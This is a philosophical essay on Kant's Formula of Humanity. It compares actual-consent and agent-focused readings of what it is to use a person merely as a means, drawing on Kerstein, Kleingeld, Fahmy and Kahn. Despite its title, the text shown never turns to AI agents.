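# Treating persons merely as means: actual, possible and rational consent readings, and what each forbids an AI agent

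## Kant's prohibition and the sentence the readings dispute

The prohibition on using people merely as means comes from the German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), who held that all of morality rests on one supreme principle, the categorical imperative. It is categorical because it binds every rational being, whatever that being wants, whereas a hypothetical imperative binds only someone who wants a certain result (save money, if you want to buy a house). Kant worded the principle in several ways. One version, which philosophers call the Formula of Humanity, requires every agent to use humanity, both in her own person and in anyone else's, "always at the same time as end and never merely as a means" (*Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, 1785, 4:429 in the standard pagination of Kant's works).

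This is probably the version that people find most compelling at first sight, as Dean remarks in *The Formula of Humanity as an End in Itself*. Opponents of slavery have appealed to it, and Kleingeld, in *How to Use Someone 'Merely as a Means'* (2020), credits it with informing the codes that govern medical research on human subjects. Samuel Kerstein, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*, notes that writers on criminal punishment, terrorism and surrogate motherhood use it too. But Onora O'Neill observes in *Between consenting adults*, first published in 1985, that although hardly any moral criticism is graver than the charge of having used somebody, people agree very little on what would make the charge true. Kant himself gives little help in settling this. Most of the modern debate goes back to one sentence in a single passage of the *Groundwork*.

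### The formula and its terms

By "humanity" Kant means the capacity to set ends and act on rational principles. A translator's note to the *Groundwork* places it, in Kant's picture of human nature, between animality, which covers the instincts for survival, procreation and company, and personality, the capacity to give ourselves moral laws and to answer for keeping them. Kleingeld separates humanity from personality less sharply and counts the capacity to set moral ends as part of humanity. The translator adds that "humanity" here means the same as "rational nature", so Kant is not restricting his principle to the human species.

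Strictly speaking, the formula concerns the humanity *in* a person, though Kant switches freely between this and the person. Kleingeld defends this by noting that someone who runs one program on a computer is using the computer. Kant reasons the same way about bodies, holding that whoever uses a part of another's body uses the person.

In ordinary talk, an end is a goal that someone sets out to bring about, but an end in itself already exists. Kant holds that the things we want have worth only because we want them, and that beings without reason, which he calls things, have worth only as means. If all worth were conditional in this way, he argues, there could be no supreme principle of action. So if there is such a principle, something must have worth in itself, and Kant takes rational beings, whom he calls persons, to have it. Their status as ends in themselves limits what anyone may do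 in pursuit of any goal.

A maxim is the general principle from which an agent reasons when acting. Kant's dishonest borrower acts on the maxim that when he needs money, he will borrow it and promise to repay it, though he knows he never will. The formula does not mention maxims, but Kleingeld points to later passages in which Kant says that a rational being must count as an end in itself in every maxim. Kerstein warns in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Treating Persons as Means* that what Kant means by "maxim" is notoriously hard to state precisely.

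The formula has two halves, a demand that we use humanity always as an end and a prohibition on using it merely as a means. An agent can fail the demand without breaking the prohibition. Kant gives four examples. A man who kills himself to escape a burdensome life uses himself merely as a means, and a man who borrows on a lying promise uses the lender that way. A man who lets his talents rot and a man who never helps anybody are instead at fault because they do nothing to further humanity. Allen Wood thinks that readers have made far too much of the prohibition and that it adds nothing to the content of the formula. Kleingeld makes a textual objection that is hard to answer. If Wood were right, Kant's sorting of the examples would make no sense, because all four men fail to promote humanity as an end.

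None of this rules out ordinary use. Kerstein notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that customers use waiters to get dinner and waiters use customers to get tips. In his lectures, Kant gives the example of a mason, whom I use to get a house and who uses me to get money. Saying that one person uses another is morally neutral by itself, and philosophers disagree about what counts as use. The word "merely" has to distinguish using the mason from using the victim of a fraud. Where that line falls matters a good deal because Kant, unlike some of his successors, allows no exceptions to the prohibition.

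### The false promise

The passage, at 4:429–430, concerns a man short of money who asks for a loan and promises to pay it back, knowing that he never will. Kant says the man will see at once that he is using another human being merely as a means, "without the end also being contained in this other". In the next sentence, Kant explains that the lender "cannot possibly be in harmony with my way of conducting myself toward him", and so cannot "contain in himself the end of this action".

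On a plain reading, the remark that the lender does not contain the end states a fact about him. He has not taken on the borrower's purpose because he doesn't know about it. He agreed to part with his money for a while, and the borrower wants to keep it for good. Kleingeld builds her reading on this. In her view, Kant objects that the lender's actual agreement is missing, and the words "cannot possibly" only explain why it is missing.

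Other readers find the test itself in "cannot possibly", but they disagree about what kind of impossibility Kant means. O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard take him literally. On their reading, the lie hides what the borrower is doing, so the lender has no chance to accept or refuse it. Korsgaard adds that a lender who sees through the lie can at most pretend to accept the promise. Derek Parfit takes Kant to mean that the lender could not *rationally* agree. Kleingeld objects that Kant never specifies the kind of impossibility, so his words fit several readings and do not especially support Parfit's.

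Translators also disagree about Kant's verb, *einstimmen*. The translation quoted above has "be in harmony with", Kleingeld has "consent to", and an older English version has "assent to". Kahn, in *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*, argues that "consent" is a mistranslation. He collects twenty passages in which Kant uses the word or its relatives, and finds that "consent" is strained or nonsensical in sixteen of them. For instance, someone's opinion of his own worth can be in or out of line with the moral law, but it makes no sense to say that it has the law's consent. Kahn thinks "align" or "attune" would be closer. This is good evidence against a consent reading that relies on the literal meaning of the verb. It is weaker evidence against consent readings in general, since one still has to explain what puts the lender out of line with the borrower, and an obvious answer is that the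 borrower has left him no chance to agree or refuse. Kahn himself grants that consent can help to explain why a particular use is wrong, but he denies that it is the criterion.

The verb's object, "my way of conducting myself toward him", is also ambiguous. It could mean the act of lying, the principle behind the act, or the borrower's use of the lender and his money.

Kant moves from agreement to purposes with the phrase "the end of this action". To contain an end is, roughly, to have it oneself. The shared-end readings start from this phrase, since the lender cannot be pursuing what the borrower is pursuing. Kerstein points out that it matters which end this is. The borrower may want the money to cure cancer, and the lender may want a cure too, but the lender presumably cannot share the borrower's nearer end of getting the money from him and never repaying it. It is also unclear whether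 Kant is stating one condition or two. He joins the phrases with "thus", as if containing the end followed from being in harmony with the conduct. Kahn, however, separates a consent condition from an end-containment condition.

Kant then adds that the conflict is even plainer in attacks on people's freedom and property. The lender doesn't know he is being deceived, but a man who watches a robber empty his house knows what is happening, so ignorance isn't what stops him from agreeing. An account that explains the false promise by the lender's ignorance alone is therefore incomplete. Kant also says here that persons must *be able* to contain the end of the very same action. This again concerns what is possible, which gives some support to those who doubt that his complaint is only about missing actual agreement.

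### What a reading has to settle

Anyone who wants to derive a usable test from this passage must choose what kind of consent counts, what the consent is to, whether to look at the person using someone or the person being used, and whether to offer a sufficient condition or a full definition. A shared-end reading replaces consent with a common purpose, but its defenders face much the same choices.

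Actual consent is agreement that a person really gives, freely and with the relevant information. Agreement obtained by deceit or manipulation does not count, and neither does agreement from someone too young or too confused to understand the matter. Actual consent may be tacit, as when someone who could protest does not. Possible consent requires only that the person can agree or refuse, and that her refusal would stop or change how she is used. Rational consent requires that she would have sufficient reasons to agree, whether or not she does.

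Hypothetical consent differs from all of these because it is a prediction that the person would agree if asked. Suppose a man takes a ladder from his neighbour's yard while she is at work. She is easygoing and would have said yes, so he has her hypothetical consent. He does not have her actual consent, and she had no chance to refuse because she doesn't know he took it. If one of the rungs is cracked and she would have to pay if he fell, she also has good reason to refuse. She would still say yes if he asked, so he has her hypothetical consent but not her rational consent.

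Korsgaard relies on this distinction when she says that the trouble with the false promise is that the lender cannot assent to it, not that he does not or would not. Writers use the terms differently, however. Kahn calls rational consent "hypothetical", because it too concerns an agreement that nobody need have given. Presumed consent is agreement that others assume when they cannot ask the person, until they find evidence against it. Kant is wary of resting duties on what people would accept. In a footnote he refuses to let the Golden Rule stand in for his formula, partly because many people would gladly go without others' help if that excused them from giving any.

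The object of consent matters because a person can agree to one part of a transaction and not to another. In a separate paper, Kahn imagines knowing that someone plans to get twenty dollars from him with a lying promise. He can agree to hand over the money but not to be deceived, because once the two of them arrange the deceit, it is no longer deceit. A person can also endorse a maxim without consenting to the use. An applicant may endorse an employer's principle of offering fair terms and still turn down the job. Kleingeld concludes that the consent must be to the particular use. In her classification, Korsgaard looks for possible consent to the action, O'Neill and Thomas Hill for possible consent to the maxim, and Parfit for rational consent to the use.

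The tests also differ in whether they consider the situation of the person used (patient-focused) or the reasoning of the user (agent-focused). Kahn discusses an example of Kerstein's in which a passenger hails a cab without knowing that the driver is under hypnosis and cannot turn down any request. The driver is unable to refuse, but the passenger may be someone who would have found another cab if the driver had objected. The two kinds of test can therefore give different results even though nobody disputes the facts. Some agent-focused tests depend on the principle from which the user acts, and others on what she could reasonably believe about the other person's consent.

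Finally, a test may give either a sufficient condition for wrongful use or a full definition of it. "If the person cannot consent, the use is wrongful" is a sufficient condition. It leaves open whether other uses are wrongful for other reasons, so a critic can refute it only by finding an innocent use that meets it. Missing some wrongful uses makes it less useful but not false. Kleingeld offers a definition, on which someone who uses a man for her own ends uses him merely as a means in all and only those cases where she does not make the use conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on his genuine actual consent. A critic can attack a definition with either an innocent use that it covers or a wrongful use that it leaves out.

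### Five cases

Philosophers try out these tests on short cases, most of them invented, five of which come up repeatedly. One is Kant's own example of the false promise, in which a borrower gets a loan by promising to repay it, knowing that he will not.

In the mugging, a man with a gun stops a passer-by and threatens to hurt her unless she gives him all her money. If she refuses, he intends to take it by force.

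A jogger collapses in a park. She is unconscious and has stopped breathing, and she carries no instructions about medical treatment. A passer-by starts to resuscitate her.

A surgeon has five patients who will die without transplants. She takes the organs of one healthy person without his consent, and the operation kills him.

In the fifth case, a man planning a surprise party for his wife lies to his sister-in-law about where he will be one afternoon, counting on her to quiet his wife's suspicions. If he told her about the party, she couldn't keep it from his wife.

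## When one person uses another at all

Using a person merely as a means requires using her. Kleingeld calls this trivial but says philosophers sometimes overlook it, including in readings based on whether people could consent to the agent's maxim. Suppose a man whose maxim is never to help anyone lets a woman drown when he could easily save her. She wants help, so she cannot agree to his maxim, and on such a reading he uses her merely as a means. But he isn't using her for anything, and Kant faults such a man only for failing to further humanity. Every reading therefore needs a test for use before its test for consent or shared ends.

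### From benefit to intention

A person can benefit from what someone else does without using them. Kerstein takes this point from the political philosopher Robert Nozick and illustrates it, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, with a runner who enjoys a stranger's singing on her usual route but doesn't use him. In Kleingeld's example, a woman buys food for a sleeping friend because she knows he will want it. He gets the food through her, but he can't be using her, because he is asleep and isn't doing anything. Responding deliberately to a person isn't always using them either. A man who frowns at someone coming towards him may only be showing her that she is unwelcome.

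In 2009 Kerstein proposed that an agent uses another if and only if she intentionally does something to the other to secure one of her ends, or as part of securing it. On this definition, a passenger who boards a bus to get across town uses the driver, and a wife who lies to her husband to keep his birthday party a surprise uses him. A pilot who drops bombs solely to kill enemy soldiers does not use bystanders, even if he foresees that the blast will harm them, because he does not intentionally do anything to them. He may still wrong them in some other way.

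The 2009 definition is too broad, however. An usher at a concert sees a small child about to fall through a balcony railing and pushes a spectator out of the way to reach the child. She has intentionally done something to the spectator for the sake of an end, so by this definition she has used the spectator. That seems wrong, because the spectator was only an obstacle, and the usher would have reached the child sooner if the spectator had stayed at home.

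T. M. Scanlon and Alexander Guerrero deal with such cases by adding a condition, which Kerstein took into his own definition in 2013. The added condition is that the agent intends the other person's presence or participation to help bring about her end. She uses him if and only if she meets this condition and also intentionally does something to or with him for the sake of that end. The passenger therefore uses the driver, because the plan depends on him, but the usher doesn't use the spectator, whose presence the plan doesn't require. The change also seems to reverse the older definition's verdict that a woman who punches a mugger to escape his grasp is using him, since his presence does nothing to help her escape. The pilot still isn't using the bystanders, but he would be if he bombed them to frighten their government into surrender, since that plan would depend on their being there.

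The contribution can come from almost anything about a person. Kerstein mentions a tourist who uses a stranger's knowledge by asking for directions, a politician who uses his constituents' fear of crime to win support for more police spending, and a doctor who uses a vein from a patient's leg to repair that patient's heart.

Kleingeld develops her own test from a different case. A woman at a music festival wants to rest after dark and, to keep out of the mud, sits down on what she takes for a large bag. It is in fact a man who has drunk himself into a coma. An onlooker might say that she is using the man as a seat, but in her own reasoning she is using a bag. Kleingeld thinks Kant would side with the woman, because his formula is an instruction to the agent on how to act, and he discusses his examples in terms of what the agent wills and has in mind. Kleingeld therefore proposes that an agent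 uses another as a means if and only if, in the practical reasoning behind the action, the other serves to realise or promote the agent's ends.

Kerstein's 2013 definition applies differently to the festival case depending on how one reads "intentionally". The woman intentionally sits on an object that she needs to be there, and that object is a man, but she does not intentionally sit on a man. If what counts is the description under which she acts, Kerstein's and Kleingeld's definitions agree about her. They also agree about the usher and the pilot, neither of whom reasons that the other people will help.

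A drawback of relying on the agent's own reasoning is that someone who never bothers to notice that his plans depend on other people would seldom use anybody, on Kleingeld's test. She can reply that he is guilty of indifference instead, but then she must rely heavily on the other half of the formula, the requirement to treat people as ends, to explain what he does wrong.

### "Use", "treat" and the doctor's patient

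Many English readers know the formula as a rule about how to *treat* people, but Kant's verb is *brauchen* or *gebrauchen*, "to use". Kleingeld traces "treat" to two influential twentieth-century translators, H. J. Paton and Lewis White Beck, and suspects they avoided "use" because "using someone as an end" sounds awkward. Kant does write this, however, and he repeats in later works that a human being must always at the same time "be used as an end". Kleingeld takes this to mean using someone in a way that fits that person's standing as an end in itself.

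The choice of verb matters because "treating" covers more than "using". A man can treat people as tools just by regarding them as things that may come in handy, without ever using them. Kleingeld also thinks the translation created the problem of the unconscious jogger. Some critics say an actual consent reading condemns the passer-by who resuscitates her, since she cannot consent. Kleingeld answers that a passer-by who acts from a principle of helping has the jogger's survival as his end and resuscitation as his means. Since he does not use the jogger herself as a means, he cannot be using her merely as a means.

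Fahmy, in *Never Merely as a Means*, is not convinced, with good reason. She finds no sign that Kerstein's argument from the jogger case depends on the word "treat", because he distinguishes treating from using with some care. By his 2013 definition, the passer-by does use the jogger, because he does something to her and could not save her if she weren't there. Fahmy argues that Kleingeld's test may well give the same result, particularly since Kleingeld accepts that whoever uses a person's body uses the person.

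The same difficulty arises for any doctor and the patient she cures. Kerstein accepts that she uses him, while Parfit finds this implausible. Those who side with Kerstein point to a physician who enrols a patient in a drug trial in the hope of improving his condition. It is natural to say that she uses him, but this may be because the trial is also meant to test whether the drug works. A better example is the surgeon who uses a vein from a patient's leg to repair another part of his body, entirely for his benefit. If using part of someone's body is using the person, she uses the patient she is curing.

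A defender of Kleingeld could say that a person does not serve an end merely because the end concerns them. Someone who waters a plant to keep it alive isn't using the plant. This distinction is reasonable and would exempt the ordinary rescuer, though perhaps not the heart surgeon, but Kleingeld's definition does not draw it. Fahmy quotes a second definition from another of Kleingeld's papers, which requires the agent to want to reach an end, believe that she can reach it by using another person as a means, and use that person in order to reach it. This doesn't help either, because it defines use in terms of "using".

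If rescuers and doctors use the people they help, a consent reading has to explain why it is all right to use someone who cannot answer. If they do not, the prohibition does not apply to their acts. Kleingeld (2024), replying to her critics in *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means*, still thinks that the absence of use settles the original jogger case, but she grants that more needs to be said and adds an appeal to presumed consent. She also denies that a police officer uses the suspect he arrests, and Fahmy finds this no more satisfying than her denial about the jogger. The denial seems easier to defend for arrests, because although the officer needs the suspect to be there, it would be strange to call the suspect a means to his own arrest.

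### Property, tissue and data

Kant counts attacks on people's property among the clearest cases of using them merely as means. Fahmy argues that Kleingeld's test cannot account for this. If a thief takes a shopping bag from an unlocked car, his practical reasoning need only include the bag, not the owner, and the owner does nothing to further his ends. So by Kleingeld's test he does not use the owner, and most thefts would fall outside a prohibition that Kant meant to cover them.

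Fahmy prefers Kerstein's definition, which in its full form refers to doing something to or with "some aspect of" the other person. She counts the victim's property, or his right to it, as such an aspect. This stretches the phrase, because a bag on a car seat is not an aspect of its owner in any ordinary sense. The owner's right to the bag might be, but the thief's plan does not need that right, since the thief could take the bag more safely if nobody owned it.

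Kleingeld replies that Fahmy overlooks how, for Kant, property belongs to a person. On Kleingeld's reading, a thief who takes someone's bag uses the owner in using the bag, just as he would if he took her kidney. Kleingeld's point is that body and property are both closely bound up with the person, not that people own their bodies as they own their luggage. Some of Kant's examples of use fit this reply. In lectures he gave while writing the *Groundwork*, he applies the verb "use" to something from another man's field and to money from another's deposit, as well as to the mason.

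This shows how theft could count as use on Kant's theory. That verdict is harder to reconcile with a test based only on the agent's reasoning, because the thief, like the woman at the festival, is thinking about a bag. But the woman has no idea that there is a man underneath her, whereas the thief presumably knows that the bag belongs to someone. If that knowledge is enough to bring the owner into his reasoning, Kleingeld can keep both her test and Kant's verdict on theft. She would then have to accept that a man who takes a stranger's umbrella, sincerely believing it is his own, has not used the stranger, which seems right.

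Tissue falls between a person's body and her property. Kant condemns having one's own tooth removed for transplant into someone else's mouth, which suggests that he would count using a person's organs as using her, at least while they are in her body. The case is less clear for cells that have been in a laboratory freezer for years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether using such specimens, or information about a person's social media activity, counts as using the person. If it does, as Kerstein notes there, the prohibition on using people merely as means extends to biobanks and technology companies.

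Information is the harder case because a fact about a person is not part of her and, in most cases, not something she owns. Fahmy takes up an example from Japa Pallikkathayil in which someone looks out of her window to see what people in the street are wearing, so that she can decide whether she needs a coat. Fahmy describes this as using them, and by Kleingeld's test it plainly is, because in the observer's reasoning the pedestrians serve her end of dressing for the weather. If a glance from a window is use, so is a company's study of what its customers do online. Use is then very common and mostly harmless, and a reading has to explain what makes some of it wrong. Fahmy would ask whether people in public places have claims to privacy that the observer ignores.

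One could object that the observer does nothing to or with the pedestrians, but by that reasoning the prohibition would not cover a company that only reads what people have already posted either, however much it profited from them. Kleingeld's test is also hard to apply to data, because an analyst may reason about columns of figures without thinking of anyone in particular. As with the thief, whether she counts as using people depends largely on whether it is enough that she knows the figures come from them.

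### Harm without use

Many serious wrongs involve no use of a person on any of these definitions. Oliver Sensen, a critic to whom Kleingeld replies, imagines a mine whose chemical runoff poisons a neighbour's well. He thinks that the formula ought to condemn this and that a prohibition limited to use cannot. Kleingeld answers that we need to know more than the harm. If the mine's owner deliberately uses the neighbour's land as a convenient dump, without asking her and out of self-interest, he uses her merely as a means. If he is careless because he doesn't care what happens to her, he does not use her at all, but he fails to further humanity as an end and so violates the formula's other half. Kleingeld accepts that her test applies only to some actions and says she designed it that way. Elsewhere she groups contempt and humiliation with negligence, as wrongs that the formula condemns even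 when no one uses anyone.

Irina Schumski, another critic, raises the case of speeding for fun. A reckless driver doesn't use the people he endangers, yet morality strictly forbids what he does. In the *Groundwork*, Kant links the prohibition on using people merely as means with strict, or perfect, duties. Imperfect duties, such as the duty to help others, leave people some latitude about whom to help, when and how. If reckless driving violates only the other half of the formula, drivers might seem to have some latitude about whether to drive recklessly.

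Kleingeld replies that the latitude covers only the ways in which someone may act on a good maxim. A person whose principle is to help others may choose between two charities, but she may not adopt a maxim of indifference. Speeding for fun always involves acting on an impermissible maxim, so the ban on it is strict. This reply removes the worry about latitude, but it assumes that the driver's maxim is impermissible. Showing this requires a fuller account of what it is to treat humanity as an end, which Kleingeld deliberately leaves aside.

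Martin Sticker thinks Kantians need a further category. As Fahmy reports, he argues that people can fail to treat others as ends through neglect, indifference and complacency, and he calls this treating someone as a mere thing. A fraud victim matters to the fraudster at least as a source of money, while the drowning woman doesn't matter even in that way to the man who walks on. Sticker wants a separate label because "failing to treat as an end" also covers someone who can't be bothered to help a friend move house, which is much less serious. A person who stays on the bank because the current would probably kill him too, but who would go in if it were safer, is not indifferent, so his refusal to help doesn't belong in this category.

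Corinna Mieth and Jakob Rosenthal, in *Blind Spots*, likewise separate treating people as irrelevant from treating them as mere obstacles. The usher in the earlier example certainly treated the spectator as an obstacle, but few would blame her, given what was about to happen to the child. She would be open to blame if she shoved people aside whenever they slowed her down. So "mere" needs explaining here as much as in "merely as a means". Mieth and Rosenthal also think that some wrongs do not amount to treating someone like a thing, because they are directed at her as a person, though in a negative way. Spite seems to be an example, since people are not spiteful towards things.

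Sticker's other criticism, in *The Use of the Formula of Humanity* (2022), is that Kleingeld's emphasis on use would restrict both halves of the formula, not only the prohibition. The single verb "use" governs both halves of Kant's sentence. If it has its narrow sense throughout, the demand to use people as ends also applies only to those we are already using, and the formula gives us no positive duties to anyone else. The man on the bank would then break neither half. Sticker suggests reading the prohibition as a rule about using people and the demand as a rule about how we treat them, though he thinks even this version faces a problem.

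In a footnote to her reply, Kleingeld largely accepts the split. She holds that the prohibition clearly concerns use, but she allows that "treating" may suit the attitude we owe to people as ends, because Kant also speaks of promoting humanity and harmonising with it, and his examples of failing to do so are not cases of use. This keeps the duty to rescue strangers within the formula, but it also weakens her complaint about Paton and Beck. If Kant's "use" can mean "treat" in one half of the sentence, we cannot infer from the verb alone that it has its narrow sense in the other half, so her case for the narrow sense has to rest mainly on his examples.

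## Actual consent readings

The simplest explanation of "merely" is that using a person is wrong if she has not agreed to it. Kerstein, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces versions of this idea to Nozick and Scanlon. Kleingeld discusses a version in which an agent uses another person merely as a means if and only if he uses her without her actual consent to serving his end in that particular way. Kleingeld calls this the bare actual consent reading because only the person's agreement matters.

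The bare reading gives the expected answer in most of the standard cases. The mason has agreed to build a house for pay. The lender has agreed to a loan, but that is not what the borrower is getting from him. The passer-by hands over her money, but only because of the gun. The surgeon's victim has agreed to nothing.

Much of the evidence that Kant had actual consent in mind comes from outside the *Groundwork*. In a transcript of his lectures on natural law, he says that a servant under contract must be an end and not merely a means, then adds, "He must also will it." In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant holds that hiring a servant requires a contract in which both sides declare their will at the same time, and that the servant may later withdraw and end it. While the contract lasts, the employer may use the servant directly for his own ends without infringing the servant's personality.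 Kant requires the same kind of agreement for loans and for any other use of someone's powers or property. So even if an employer is certain that a cook would be better off in his kitchen and has every reason to accept, he may not put her to work until she says yes.

Most of these passages are about contracts, which require agreement regardless of the Formula of Humanity. They show that Kant thought consent necessary in such dealings, but they are weaker evidence that he meant it as the general test. Kant also applied the principle poorly. Kleingeld stresses in her 2024 reply to her critics that he was defending the enslavement of Africans and indigenous Americans during the years when he wrote the *Groundwork*. She argues elsewhere that he gave up his racial hierarchy in the mid-1790s.

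Kahn points out in *Consent and the Mere Means Principle* that other passages in Kant count against the reading. Kant holds that people who have sex outside marriage use each other merely as means, even if both are willing. He also thinks that a servile person wrongs himself by letting others value him merely as a means, and a servile person may well agree to this. Kahn argues that actual consent cannot have been Kant's test if someone can consent and still be used merely as a means. He adds that servile people exist even if Kant's views on sex are absurd, so those who want a Kantian principle rather than Kant's own should not rest it on consent either.

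### What counts as consent

O'Neill objects that agreement can be spurious, for instance when someone obtains it by a trick. Kleingeld thinks this is a reason to define genuine consent rather than abandon consent as the test. The person must be competent, must not be deceived or manipulated, and must understand what end she is to serve, how the other person plans to use her, and what this will require of her. Someone who signs up for a sleep study has therefore not agreed to let the researchers sell recordings of her snoring, even if she would not have minded. Kerstein adds that the person must not be agreeing under coercion.

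Kleingeld leaves several details open, including how much information is enough, whether consent must be explicit, and whether consent to a general policy covers each application of it. *Giving Consent* (2025) defends the view that an act is one of consent if and only if the person believes that by doing it she gives someone permission. If that is right, silence amounts to consent only when the silent person believes she is giving permission by staying silent. A new employee who says nothing because it hasn't occurred to her that she could object would not have consented.

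Kahn notes that writers on informed consent distinguish between whether the doctor supplied enough information and whether the patient has it. A patient who has read up on her operation may be fully informed even if her doctor tells her nothing. Another may be too distracted to take in a careful explanation. On the bare reading, only what the patient knows and agrees to matters, whereas on Kleingeld's own account we first consider what the doctor does.

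Kleingeld holds that people should not consent to some things, such as helping with a deception or selling themselves into slavery, and that others should not ask them to. In other cases, the duty to help others may oblige a person to consent. Even then, no one may go ahead without her consent, so someone who tricks an egoist into giving to a good cause still uses him merely as a means.

### The jogger and the dictator

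Even with these conditions, the bare reading seems to forbid some innocent uses and allow some terrible ones. The usual example of an innocent use is a passer-by who resuscitates a collapsed jogger. If he uses her at all, he does so without her consent.

To show what the reading excuses, Kleingeld imagines a dictator who selects prisoners for dangerous medical experiments from an ethnic group she is exterminating. The experiments are expected to produce knowledge that would benefit the rest of humanity. One prisoner is an act-utilitarian, who believes that the right act is whatever does the most good overall. He thinks the benefits far outweigh his agony, so he genuinely consents. The dictator, who had assumed that nobody would consent and does not care whether anyone does, laughs with contempt when she hears about it.

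On the bare reading, the dictator uses all her prisoners merely as means except the one who consents. Yet she does the same thing to all of them, for the same reason, and would have done it to him even if he had refused. Kleingeld concludes that his consent is not connected to her conduct in a way that could improve it.

A defender of the bare reading can plausibly say that most prisoners can't give valid consent, since they would be agreeing out of fear. But Kleingeld's utilitarian isn't agreeing because of any threat. He knows what is going to happen to him and would have volunteered if he had been free. The defender might insist that his consent is worthless anyway, because the dictator would have ignored a refusal. That may be true, but then the test is whether a refusal would have counted rather than whether he agreed.

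### Consent as a matter of moral principle

Kleingeld keeps actual consent but focuses on how the agent reasons about it. On her definition, an agent uses another person merely as a means when she uses that person for her own ends without making this use conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on the person's consent. Consent here means genuine actual consent to being used in a particular manner for the agent's end. An agent can therefore use someone merely as a means even if that person consents, if the consent plays no part in her reasoning.

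The second condition rests on a contrast between persons and property. I alone decide whether to use my hammer, but whether I use another person is partly up to her, because she is an end in itself and her freedom limits mine. If she refuses, I have to find another permissible means, wait, or give up my goal. If morality requires the goal, as it does with helping people in need, I must not give it up, but I still have to pursue it without using her.

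Kleingeld bases the consent condition on Kant's statement that a rational being must serve as "the limiting condition" on the ends that people choose for themselves. She does not think that every maxim must contain a clause about consent, since Kant's own examples of good maxims contain none. She compares the condition to a general rider on a person's reasoning. A customer need not think about whether the waiter is willing each time he orders soup, as long as he would refuse to be served by someone the restaurant was holding captive.

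The dictator has no such limit, so she uses the utilitarian merely as a means, just as she uses the others. This would remain true if she experimented only on people who agree. Kleingeld imagines her doing so because she perversely finds it funny. Consent then affects whom she picks, but only as a matter of taste, and she would pick those who protested most loudly if she felt like it. The words "as a matter of moral principle" exclude this kind of selection by requiring the agent to respect consent because of what persons are, not because it suits her.

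The same reasoning applies to slavery. A slaveholder who lets the people he enslaves rest during the hottest hours gives them something they want, but the decision is still his alone. If he adopted the principle of using them only with their consent, they would in effect no longer be slaves. If somebody volunteers to become a slave, her new master must at that moment adopt the principle of using her without asking, so he uses her merely as a means even though she agreed to become his slave.

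Kleingeld also notes that this fits the rules for medical research well. Those rules require the researcher to make participation depend on consent by following procedures for informing people and letting them choose. If she skipped the procedures, she could not excuse herself by showing afterwards that all her subjects had been willing.

However, an ordinary purchase can fail the second condition, which requires an agent to make his use of others conditional on their consent as a matter of principle. Parfit imagines a gangster who regards a barista as nothing but a tool for getting coffee and would treat her in whatever way served him best. He pays her only because it suits him today. On Kleingeld's account he therefore uses her merely as a means, even though she has sold a coffee at the normal price and has nothing to complain about. The same goes for people who respect a refusal only because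 they are afraid of the police. If buying coffee can violate Kant's prohibition, it is unclear what anyone should do differently to comply with it.

### A wrong maxim and a permissible act

Kleingeld discusses this problem through the example of a would-be hero who roams parks looking for unconscious people to resuscitate because he wants to be famous. He doesn't care about the unconscious jogger he finds, and would leave her to die if saving her didn't benefit him. By Kleingeld's definition, he uses her merely as a means when he resuscitates her. It seems to follow either that he ought not to resuscitate her, which is absurd, or that using people merely as means is sometimes permissible, which Kant denies.

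Kleingeld rejects both conclusions by separating the outward action from the maxim behind it. Kant makes the same distinction when he says that a shopkeeper who charges children the regular price because it is good for business acts in accord with duty but not from duty. Likewise, resuscitating the jogger is permissible and may well be required, but the would-be hero is at fault for the maxim he acts on.

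Schumski and Sensen both asked in 2024 how a rule about maxims can forbid any outward actions. Kleingeld replies that an action is strictly prohibited if the only way to perform it is to use someone merely as a means. One surgeon might take an unsuspecting man's organs on a utilitarian principle and another for money. Since neither asks for his consent, both use him merely as a means, and we need not know their exact maxims to know that the action is wrong. She says the same about stealing and about overcharging children. Buying coffee is different because a person can do it without using anyone merely as a means. She calls the argument somewhat tentative, since Kant never explains how he gets from maxims to outward actions.

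Sensen describes a "quick thinker" who physically moves other people for his own purposes and happens to benefit them. Sensen thinks the quick thinker acts rightly. Kleingeld disagrees, because nothing in the case prevents the quick thinker from asking first, and a lucky result does not make up for his failure to ask.

The distinction answers the worry about the gangster, who may buy his coffee but should change his attitude. It also means that the prohibition has two separate uses, judging an agent's reasoning and judging the act. If we know that somebody has used another person merely as a means, we know that their reasoning was bad, but not yet whether they should have acted differently.

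### When the agent is mistaken

If an agent's reasoning determines whether she treats another person merely as a means, believing that the person consents might be enough for her to avoid doing so. Schumski calls this view radical and contrasts it with a moderate view, on which the belief must also be true. Kleingeld accepts the radical view with a restriction.

Kleingeld describes a conscientious medical researcher, Immanuela, who experiments only on people who have given informed consent and takes proper care to obtain it. But one subject's identical twin, a trickster, signed in her place, so the subject herself never consented. Kleingeld holds that Immanuela does not use this subject merely as a means. Another researcher, Maleficent, often experiments on people she fully believes have not consented. Even if they have all in fact consented, but to Maleficent's own twin, who kept the records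 to herself, Maleficent still uses them merely as means.

These verdicts are right about the two researchers, but they leave out the complaint of Immanuela's subject. She underwent an experiment she never agreed to, and her complaint is serious even if it is against her sister. On a patient-focused account, we could say that somebody used her without her consent, but on Kleingeld's account we have to express the complaint in some other way.

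The restriction concerns mistakes that are the agent's own fault. Schumski imagines a man who has sex with a woman believing that she consents, though he should realize from her visible discomfort that she doesn't. Kleingeld replies that the agent is responsible for obtaining genuine consent. If the man pressured the woman into saying yes, or didn't take her "no" seriously, he uses her merely as a means whatever he believes.

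This verdict is clearly right, but it doesn't follow immediately from Kleingeld's definition. A man who ignores a "no" has not made sex conditional on consent at all, but a man who sincerely accepts the principle and carelessly misreads the signs seems to have done so and merely applied the principle badly. For the verdict to cover him too, Kleingeld has to hold that making something conditional on consent includes taking care to find out whether there is any. That is reasonable, since a driver who says he never drives after more than one glass, but doesn't count his glasses, has not really made his driving conditional on how much he drinks.

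Kahn thinks the passenger of the hypnotised cab driver fails Kleingeld's test, because the driver only appears to consent. This no longer follows after the 2024 reply. The passenger had no reason to suspect hypnosis, and if he would have looked for another cab had the driver objected, he is in much the same position as Immanuela.

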